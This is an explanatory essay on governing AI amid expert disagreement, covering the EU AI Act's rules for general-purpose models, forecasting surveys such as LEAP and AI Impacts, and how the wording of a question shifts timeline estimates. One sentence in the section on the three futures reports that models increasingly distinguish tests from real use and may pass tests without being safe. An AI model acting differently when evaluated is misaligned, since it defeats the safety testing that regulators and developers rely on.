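# Governing AI when experts disagree about how it will develop

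## Why rules for AI depend on forecasts

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union (EU) law on how companies and public bodies may build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Legislators took more than three years to pass it, and regulators waited another two for some of their powers. When a law takes that long, its drafters have to forecast what AI will be able to do by the time the rules apply, whether or not they say so. This is hard because experts' estimates of when AI will match or surpass people range from next year to the next century, and a rule that suits one of those futures can be useless or harmful in another. The drafters of the AI Act ran into this problem when the technology changed during their negotiations.

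### The chapter missing from the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU body that proposes laws, published its draft AI law in April 2021. The law would sort AI systems by their "intended purpose", an idea the Commission took from product safety law, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum*. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, required some systems to disclose that they were AI, and left the rest almost unregulated. The strict duties would apply to a program that screens job applicants, for example, but not to a spam filter.

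This was a sensible way to regulate the AI of the previous decade. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that engineers using traditional machine learning needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task. Even a small change could make a model fail. For example, one that found brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did much worse on similar scans from another. If each model does one job, a regulator can judge most of the risk by looking at the job. Regulators can't do this with general-purpose models, because developers train them on huge amounts of data and other companies then adapt them to thousands of tasks. The think tank Bruegel, in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, called the draft a poor fit for such models because it followed a legal tradition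 in which a product has one well-defined purpose.

The Commission had tried to allow for change. It called the draft "future-proof" and reserved the power to update two lists, one of techniques that count as AI and one of high-risk uses within areas fixed in advance. But the high-risk list covered only dangers that had already appeared or seemed likely "in the near future", and updating either list would not have let the Commission impose duties on the maker of a model with no particular use. The draft mentioned pre-trained models in passing, in a recital (an explanatory clause) saying that their suppliers should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies building on them.

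EU legislators were already working on rules for general-purpose AI when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The dates therefore don't quite fit the usual account, which Gstrein and colleagues roughly follow, that ChatGPT took the legislators by surprise. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) recounts that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit where Uuk works, and other groups pointed out the draft AI Act's gap on general-purpose AI in August 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, began to discuss separate treatment for such AI that November. Uuk helped to shape the resulting provisions and so has a stake in this account, but the Council's press release, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), supports it. The Council adopted a text with new provisions on general-purpose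 AI on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and far too soon for them to have been a response to it.

ChatGPT changed how far legislators were willing to go. The Council's text had left the Commission to decide later, in secondary rules, how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In June the European Parliament adopted a position that wrote duties for the underlying models directly into the law. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session.

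The resulting chapter now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give the companies building on the model the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers have to meet only the last two requirements, unless their model poses "systemic risk". Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack, report serious incidents and protect the models from intruders. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, though the EU has postponed other parts of the Act.

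The new chapter also rests on a forecast. To identify the most capable models, legislators chose the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A negotiating note of 28 November 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The law in force, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, sets it at 10^25. A tenfold change so late in the negotiations suggests that the negotiators had little settled knowledge to guide them. The threshold also works only as long as training computation tracks ability. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that progress increasingly comes from techniques applied after a model's initial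 training. One of these lets a model do more computing while it works out an answer, and a count of training operations does not include that extra computing. The Act does oblige the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, which allows more room for correction on this point than the 2021 draft did.

### What three futures would require

The AI Act's drafters misjudged what kind of AI was coming, and misjudging how fast AI will develop could matter as much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public, and gave them three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030.

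| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI researchers compress years of work into months or days |
| Office work | AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI handles almost all such jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers |
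| Physical work | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots wash dishes as fast as people; robotaxis drive wherever people can | Robots can assist in any home or factory |

In these scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it can use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used. Even in the rapid case, regulation, social norms or difficulty fitting AI into existing work could slow adoption for years.

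The research is most explicit about labor policy. Drawing on earlier studies, Karger and colleagues note that slow, uneven adoption favors help for particular groups of workers, while fast and broad automation may call for changes to taxation and redistribution on a scale without peacetime precedent. Targeted help has a decent record. One study they cite found that the US program for workers displaced by trade shortened spells of unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised participants' cumulative earnings by more than $18,000. Such a program would suit the slow scenario, and a larger version might be enough for the moderate one. But retraining only works if there are other jobs to train for. In the rapid scenario, economists in the survey expect the share of American adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop, or some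 10 million jobs. Even so, 72% of the economists support retraining, while 37% support a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee.

The survey did not cover model testing, so the testing needs described here are inferred from the scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI mostly assists, and a person usually sees its output before it has any effect. Checking each application, as the Commission proposed in 2021, would catch many of the important problems. In the moderate scenario, a model can work on its own for the equivalent of a week, so a regulator would want to test the model itself, and again after each update. In the rapid scenario, a yearly inspection could miss several generations of research, and human inspectors may not keep up. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that automated evaluation may become necessary despite its own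 risks. Testing is already getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and a model that can do this may pass a test without being safe.

In the slow scenario, the security problem is mainly more of the AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images that police and banks already deal with. In the rapid scenario, stealing a copy of a model would give the thief the equivalent of a research staff. Developers would have to guard their models against foreign intelligence services and start building those defenses before the models existed. Slow adoption is much less reassuring here than in labor policy, because millions of jobs disappear only if thousands of employers change how they work, while one thief with one copy can do damage at once.

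International agreements take the longest to put in place. Under slow progress, governments could get by with shared technical standards and broad statements of principle, such as the convention on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. Under rapid progress, they might want binding limits on what anyone may build, with inspections, because a country a few months ahead in automated research could gain a great deal by breaking the agreement. The AI Act gives a rough idea of how long this could take. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from August 2026, five years and three months later. An agreement begun in December 2026 that took as long would become enforceable in March 2032, after the date of all three scenarios. The EU's member states also already had a common parliament, court and market, none of which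 rival powers share.

### The price of acting early or late

Disagreement about how AI will develop would matter little if governments could wait to see which scenario arrives. The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the classic account of the problem with waiting in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes the book's best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. As the law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, this is partly because a technology's effects show only once people have built it into products, sold it widely and arranged their lives and businesses around it, and those arrangements make it hard to alter.

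Legislators avoided the dilemma with the AI Act through lucky timing. ChatGPT appeared while they were still negotiating the text, so they could add a chapter. If it had appeared two years later, after the Act became law, adding that chapter would have required a new legislative procedure.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes, and favoring many small installations over a few giant ones that would be very hard to abandon. General-purpose AI looks bad by these standards. A handful of companies supply models to many products, and Kolt and colleagues point out that a minor defect in one such model can spread to every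 setting that depends on it.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In Collingridge's account, waiting at least brings knowledge. With AI, a year of waiting may bring less knowledge than expected, because researchers can spend that year studying models that companies have already replaced.

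Kolt and colleagues go further and argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence comes in. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The comparison is imperfect, because epidemiologists facing a new outbreak broadly agree on how infections spread, and nobody has an equivalent understanding of AI. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, accepts that governments must act before they have proof, but holds that speculative claims cannot justify broad restrictions. The weight an early warning deserves therefore depends on the quality of the forecast behind it.

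### How to read a forecast

Forecasters express their beliefs as probabilities. A forecast of AI progress often attaches a probability to a date, such as a 50% chance that AI reaches some level by 2040. Some forecasts are conditional, meaning they give the chance of one thing if another happens first. Karger and colleagues asked both what would happen to the economy and what would happen to it if AI progress were rapid, to separate views about AI from views about its effects.

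Surveys summarize many people's answers. Suppose seven experts name the year in which they expect some milestone, and say 2028, 2030, 2033, 2040, 2050, 2065 and 2100. The median is the middle answer, 2040. The quartiles mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers, here at 2030 and 2065, and the gap between them shows how much the experts disagree. The average is about 2049. If the last expert had said 2300, the average would jump to 2078 but the median would stay at 2040, which is why surveys of AI experts usually report medians. A median can also mislead, because a lawmaker who heard only "2040" would not learn that two of the seven experts expect the milestone by 2030.

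Probabilities are most useful when people agree on them. A safety measure that costs €1 billion and would prevent €20 billion of damage if a certain danger arose pays for itself, on average, when the chance of that danger exceeds 5%. An insurer with decades of accident records can do this calculation with some confidence. But if one respected expert puts the chance at 1% and another at 30%, the expected benefit is €0.2 billion by the first estimate and €6 billion by the second, so the measure is worthwhile only by the second. A lawmaker could average the two estimates, but the result would depend on which experts were consulted.

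Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or on the model that would produce those probabilities. People disagree about whether AI is such a case. Karger and colleagues asked people to assign probabilities to three scenarios, and the average economist gave 61% to moderate or rapid progress. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on economic policy, declined to assign probabilities to its own AI scenarios for 2030. According to Xavier, the OECD considers them all plausible, from a plateau to an acceleration, and finds the evidence too thin to rule any out.

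A lawmaker therefore has to ask why experts disagree, and what to do in the meantime, since a law begun today may not be enforced for five years. If the disagreement comes mostly from how surveys ask their questions, better surveys should reduce it. If experts hold different theories of how technology develops, the disagreement may last until events show which theory is right.

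## How far apart the experts are

Newspapers tend to quote people with atypical views about AI: chief executives who expect human-level AI within two or three years, and professors who think the whole approach is a dead end. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives a better picture of the views in between. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, has been asking the panel's members for probabilities about AI since June 2025.

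### Who sits on the panel

To recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, the institute listed computer scientists with highly cited or top-rated papers, leading economists, staff of companies that build AI models, and researchers at policy organizations such as RAND and Brookings (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI, and let panelists recommend colleagues. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, and to about 1,400 members of the American public.

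The institute sends out a new survey of five or six forecasting questions roughly every month. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The institute decides in advance how it will settle each question so that it can score the answers later. It keeps surveying the same people, so it can see whether individuals change their minds.

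Most of the people invited to the panel never joined. The institute's lists held about 4,000 people, 280 of whom completed a survey; the other panelists came through TIME's lists or recommendations. Those who joined differed somewhat from those invited. Some 28% had ties to effective altruism, a social movement some of whose members work on preventing catastrophes from AI, compared with 14% of the people invited. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of the invitees but only 8% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to the overrepresented groups and more to the others, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting can only correct for traits that the researchers recorded, and a computer scientist who ignored the invitation because the questions seemed silly may have the same recorded traits as one who accepted.

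### When AGI might arrive

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the institute's demanding definition. The system must be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times what the equivalent human labor costs. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It doesn't need a robot body, but a system that writes superb software would fail the test if it couldn't do most of an accountant's job.

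The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

These years apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the chances have to be multiplied by 80%. Someone who held the median views would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is. Disagreement between experts, which the quartiles in the earlier example of seven experts measured, adds to that range.

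The question is also about when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which may be later than its actual arrival. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 might think that colleagues won't acknowledge it until 2045.

The survey records views from spring 2026, and some of its shorter-term forecasts were soon outdated. The panel predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. All three groups' medians fell between three and four hours, but before the survey closed, a new model had passed three hours.

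### How much AI might change society

The institute also asks panelists how much AI will affect people's lives, since little about that can be inferred from a predicted date for AGI. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Panelists assign each level a probability that AI will reach it by 2040, and the probabilities add up to 100%.

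| Level | Example | Experts' average | Superforecasters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower: technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The institute had asked the same question in summer 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026. Over the nine months between surveys, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level,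 while 11% lowered theirs by as much.

Later surveys asked what would follow if AI progress by 2030 turned out slow or rapid, in scenarios like those described earlier. The panel expects rapid progress to bring larger benefits and larger dangers. In the survey of June and July 2026, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress, but 500,000 after rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. In the previous survey, rapid progress also raised the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe this century from 2% to 10% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).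 The institute counts an event as a catastrophe only if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

The panel expects governments to act long before AGI exists. The median expert gives even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median date for AGI is twenty years later. On 12 June 2026, just after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on a first release because Anthropic had already released the models.

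In its first survey, the institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of events. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and people usually quote this figure as the panel's estimate of how likely rapid progress is. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out the mistake. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid, would have answered 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. The institute has since corrected its wording, but lawmakers still can't use the 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario.

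### Company leaders and skeptics

In statements collected by Murphy and colleagues, people who run AI companies expect AGI far sooner than the panel does. In December 2024, Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. He put the chance that it would surpass all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. A month later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

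These leaders have since grown more confident. In spring 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, and expected it within a couple of years (R&D World, 2026). By August both Altman and Musk were saying that the singularity had begun (The Week, *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). The singularity is the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself. On 1 December Altman predicted that progress would speed up again in 2027, after speeding up in 2026 (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026).

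Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, used to be more cautious than his peers about when human-level AI would arrive. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces his estimates: five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or a little sooner in May 2026, and two to three years in October 2026. News outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures, as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes, but his timeline has clearly shortened. The latest date in his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months.

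Part of the gap between these leaders and the panel comes from how they define AGI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Brockman's AGI would still be "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than at others, whereas LEAP's definition requires high performance in every non-physical occupation.

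Definitions do not explain the gap with Hassabis, though. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he suggests testing for this by training one only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In that respect his standard is higher than the panel's. The gap is also not explained by when the forecasts were made, since in May 2026, the month the panel's survey closed, his forecast was already about twenty years earlier than the median expert's.

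The leaders of AI companies may know more than other experts. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that these leaders have the best view of the next generation of models and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic. They also gain when investors believe that AGI is close, and people who doubted it would have been less likely to found these companies. Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention. Lawmakers should treat such statements as informed but not neutral.

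The same review reports forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. In February 2026 its users put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, much closer to the companies' forecasts than to LEAP's. Their definition of AGI includes robotic skills, which should make their dates later, but the people who choose to answer seem unusually interested in AI, which may make their dates earlier.

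The best-known skeptics reject the companies' forecasts for technical reasons. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, told an audience in Paris on 16 September 2026 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting the next words in a text. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), LeCun favors systems that build an internal model of the physical world and use it to anticipate what will happen. Someone could accept his view and still expect human-level AI soon, if they thought the systems he favors would succeed quickly. LeCun is no more neutral than the people he criticizes, since he runs an AI company, AMI Labs, and promotes his own architecture.

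In August 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that if there is ever a single moment that people later call the singularity, it will not come this decade. He also complained, fairly, that the executives announcing it had not said what they meant. His forecast is fairly modest and sounds extreme mainly in comparison with Altman's and Musk's. Most LEAP experts would probably agree with it, since the typical member gives AGI only a one-in-five chance by 2039.

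When a forecaster expects AGI also does not determine what that person wants from governments. Hassabis expects AGI by 2029, yet in the October interview he argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". At about the same time, he warned that the industry faced a serious security incident within roughly two years unless companies and governments raised their safety standards.

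### Disagreement inside each profession

These differences do not follow professional lines, despite the popular belief that economists doubt AI will change much while engineers at AI companies expect a revolution. If the differences did follow professional lines, a lawmaker could correct for each adviser's profession, or appoint one adviser from each and take a position midway between them.

Murphy and colleagues found few statistically significant differences between the forecasts of the panel's four professions. They took 68 forecasts on which one direction clearly meant faster progress and compared each profession with each of the others, making 408 comparisons. Only 32 showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold they used. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences, and only 20 of the industry experts worked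 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Still, a large difference between economists and engineers would probably have shown up.

The panel is widely split, but the professions give similar answers, so most of the disagreement must be within each profession. In the written explanations, one expert saw nothing since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years, while another called the progress over the same period immense and thought that highly autonomous systems could follow. A hearing with a computer scientist, an economist, an executive and a policy researcher may therefore look balanced but miss half the range of opinion. To find that range, a lawmaker would have to ask potential witnesses for their forecasts before choosing among them.

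### Doubt and disagreement

Forecasts can cover a wide range because each expert is unsure, or because experts are confident in different answers. LEAP's design lets researchers measure both. On questions about quantities, each expert gives a middle estimate, a value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a value they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The researchers fit a probability curve to each expert's three numbers and combine the curves into one.

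They measure the spread of the combined curve by its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, splits this into two parts. If X is the outcome and F is a forecaster picked at random, then

Var(X) = E[Var(X | F)] + Var(E[X | F])

The first part is the average of the forecasters' own variances, which measures how uncertain they are individually. The second is the variance of their individual averages, which measures how much they disagree with each other.

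Suppose two forecasters predict what share of new-drug sales will come from drugs discovered with AI. Forecaster A thinks 10% and 20% are equally likely, and forecaster B thinks 40% and 50% are equally likely. A's average is 15%, and both of A's outcomes lie 5 points from it, so A's variance is 5 squared, or 25. B's average is 45%, and B's variance is also 25. The two averages each lie 15 points from their midpoint of 30%, so the variance between them is 15 squared, or 225. The total variance is 25 + 225 = 250, and disagreement between the forecasters accounts for 90% of it. The second row of the table swaps one outcome between the forecasters.

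| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Doubt | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident but opposed | 10% or 20% | 40% or 50% | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| Unsure but similar | 10% or 40% | 20% or 50% | 225 | 25 | 250 |

The combined forecast is the same in both rows: 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, all equally likely. A lawmaker should handle the two cases differently but can't tell them apart from the combined forecast alone. In the first row, the advice depends almost entirely on which forecaster the lawmaker calls, and at least one of them must be wrong. Averaging the two gives 30%, which neither considers possible, so it makes more sense to ask why they differ and what evidence would show which of them is right. In the second row, the choice of forecaster makes little difference because both admit they do not know. The lawmaker then needs a rule that works at both 10% and 50%, or one that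 is easy to change.

LEAP's experts fall almost exactly between these cases. Murphy and colleagues analyzed all the questions in the first three surveys that let experts express their uncertainty. They attribute 49% of the variation to the forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. The shares depend on the shape of the fitted curves, especially at the extremes, and vary by question.

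The institute asked what share of 2040 sales revenue from recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. The median expert said 25%. A quarter of the experts said 10% or less, and another quarter said 50% or more. The typical expert's own range ran from 10% to 43%, nearly as wide as the spread among the experts. Superforecasters usually expect a little less from AI than the experts do, but here they put the share at 45%.

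An official planning for 2040 could therefore consult two well-qualified people and hear from one that AI will be a minor source of new drugs and from the other that it will be the main one. It would be worth asking them why, and researchers have begun to do this systematically on some subjects. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about economic growth mainly because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it will arrive. But if the panel's members resolved all their differences and stayed as unsure of their own forecasts as they are now, about half of the variation would remain.

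## How wording and the choice of respondents change the answers

Some of the disagreement among experts comes from how surveys measure it. Two groups of researchers with the same views can forecast very different dates if they are asked slightly different questions, and a survey of people who work on AI risk will get different answers from a survey of people who don't. The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has asked randomly chosen groups of AI researchers the same questions in different wordings.

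### Tasks and occupations

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals answered the AI Impacts survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some of the researchers forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions came with instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service.

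The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), but a 50% chance only by 2116 that they could do every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL). Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. The 69-year gap comes from the questions, not from one group being more cautious, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. A similar gap appears in every round.

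| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from the newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so even the latest figures are about two years old.

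Nobody knows why the gap is so large. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), attributes the later date for FAOL to the economic deployment it assumes FAOL requires. That would explain a delay of some decades, but the question's instructions explicitly excluded adoption. Some respondents may have ignored them.

Grace and colleagues point to two other differences. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering about FAOL could allow for wars or bans on research. The FAOL question also came after respondents had forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such an occupation probably leads people to choose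 a later date for all jobs. Researchers may also not think of an occupation as a collection of tasks, in which case the two questions are less similar than they look.

Commentators disagree about how to handle the gap. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues that researchers cannot mean both dates, that they think more clearly about tasks, and that readers should ignore 2116 except to compare it with other years' answers to the same question. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data and gave both questions equal weight, which puts the 50% date at 2073. Ignoring 2116 requires an independent reason to think that the HLMI wording captures what researchers believe, and thezvi's main reason is that 2047 is more plausible. Adamczewski's approach avoids choosing between the questions but produces a date that matches neither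 set of answers.

Most readers see only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Changes over time are easier to interpret than any single date because AI Impacts has kept the wording nearly the same. The HLMI forecast moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. The survey also grew from two publication venues to six in 2023, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. The researchers expected AI to do most of those tasks within a decade, so the dates had less room to move, but their general view of AI still seems to have changed more than their view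 of particular abilities.

### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts ran a second test of wording inside the same survey. Half of the respondents named the years in which they thought the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received a set of years and gave a probability for each. The two formats should produce the same forecast. Someone who thinks that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should say "20 years" in the first format and "50%" when asked about 20 years in the second. Adamczewski's analysis includes the median answers before any processing:

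| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance reach 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL)? | 50% | 10% |

Researchers who named the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 20 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 40 years away. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the figures were 17 and 34 years, still a factor of two apart. The form of the question also changed the answers about a job that everyone understands. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

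One plausible reason is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% implies that the milestone will be reached, while asking about the next ten years makes it easy to answer "probably not yet". Neither format is obviously right, so AI Impacts combines them, and the published date of 2047 blends two quite different forecasts.

To blend the answers, Grace and colleagues first fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, showing how that person's probability rises over time. Then, for each year, they average the probabilities across all respondents, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. Averaging the years directly would not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for when FAOL reaches a 50% chance was about 784,000 years.

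Adamczewski found that the fitted curves misrepresent some individuals. One respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but that person's curve showed 99.98%. Curves that passed through every answer still gave almost the same overall result, so the statistical processing matters much less than the questions do.

### The scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with wording in LEAP. It asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario for 2030, but first reported the answers as probabilities. Bouchard (2025) began the public criticism that November with *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The following month, the blogger titotal wrote the fuller account of the error mentioned earlier.

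An example adapted from titotal's post shows how far the two numbers can differ. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the panel to choose it anyway if progress is slower. The average share to expect is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The most likely share, though, is 20%. The expert's best answer depends on how the institute scores it. A penalty based on the size of the error favors 20%, while one based on its square favors 36%, because squaring penalizes large misses more heavily. The institute used squared errors, so an expert who believed 23% should have answered 36%.

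Few respondents will have worked this out while answering the questionnaire. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster has admitted to answering with a plain probability. The published average therefore mixes answers to at least two questions in unknown proportions. The institute had corrected its description of the question by 2 December 2025, but that doesn't make it possible to separate the answers.

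The institute's researchers asked panelists to forecast their colleagues' votes so that the forecasts could be scored. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute will be able to count the panel's votes and compare every forecast with them. This wording also limits the influence of a stubborn expert who would call progress rapid whatever happened. titotal accepts that scoring is useful and suggests adding a direct question about the probability of each scenario, which would take little effort. The institute replied that none of its main findings depended on this item, and titotal agrees that the criticism applies to one of the 18 questions.

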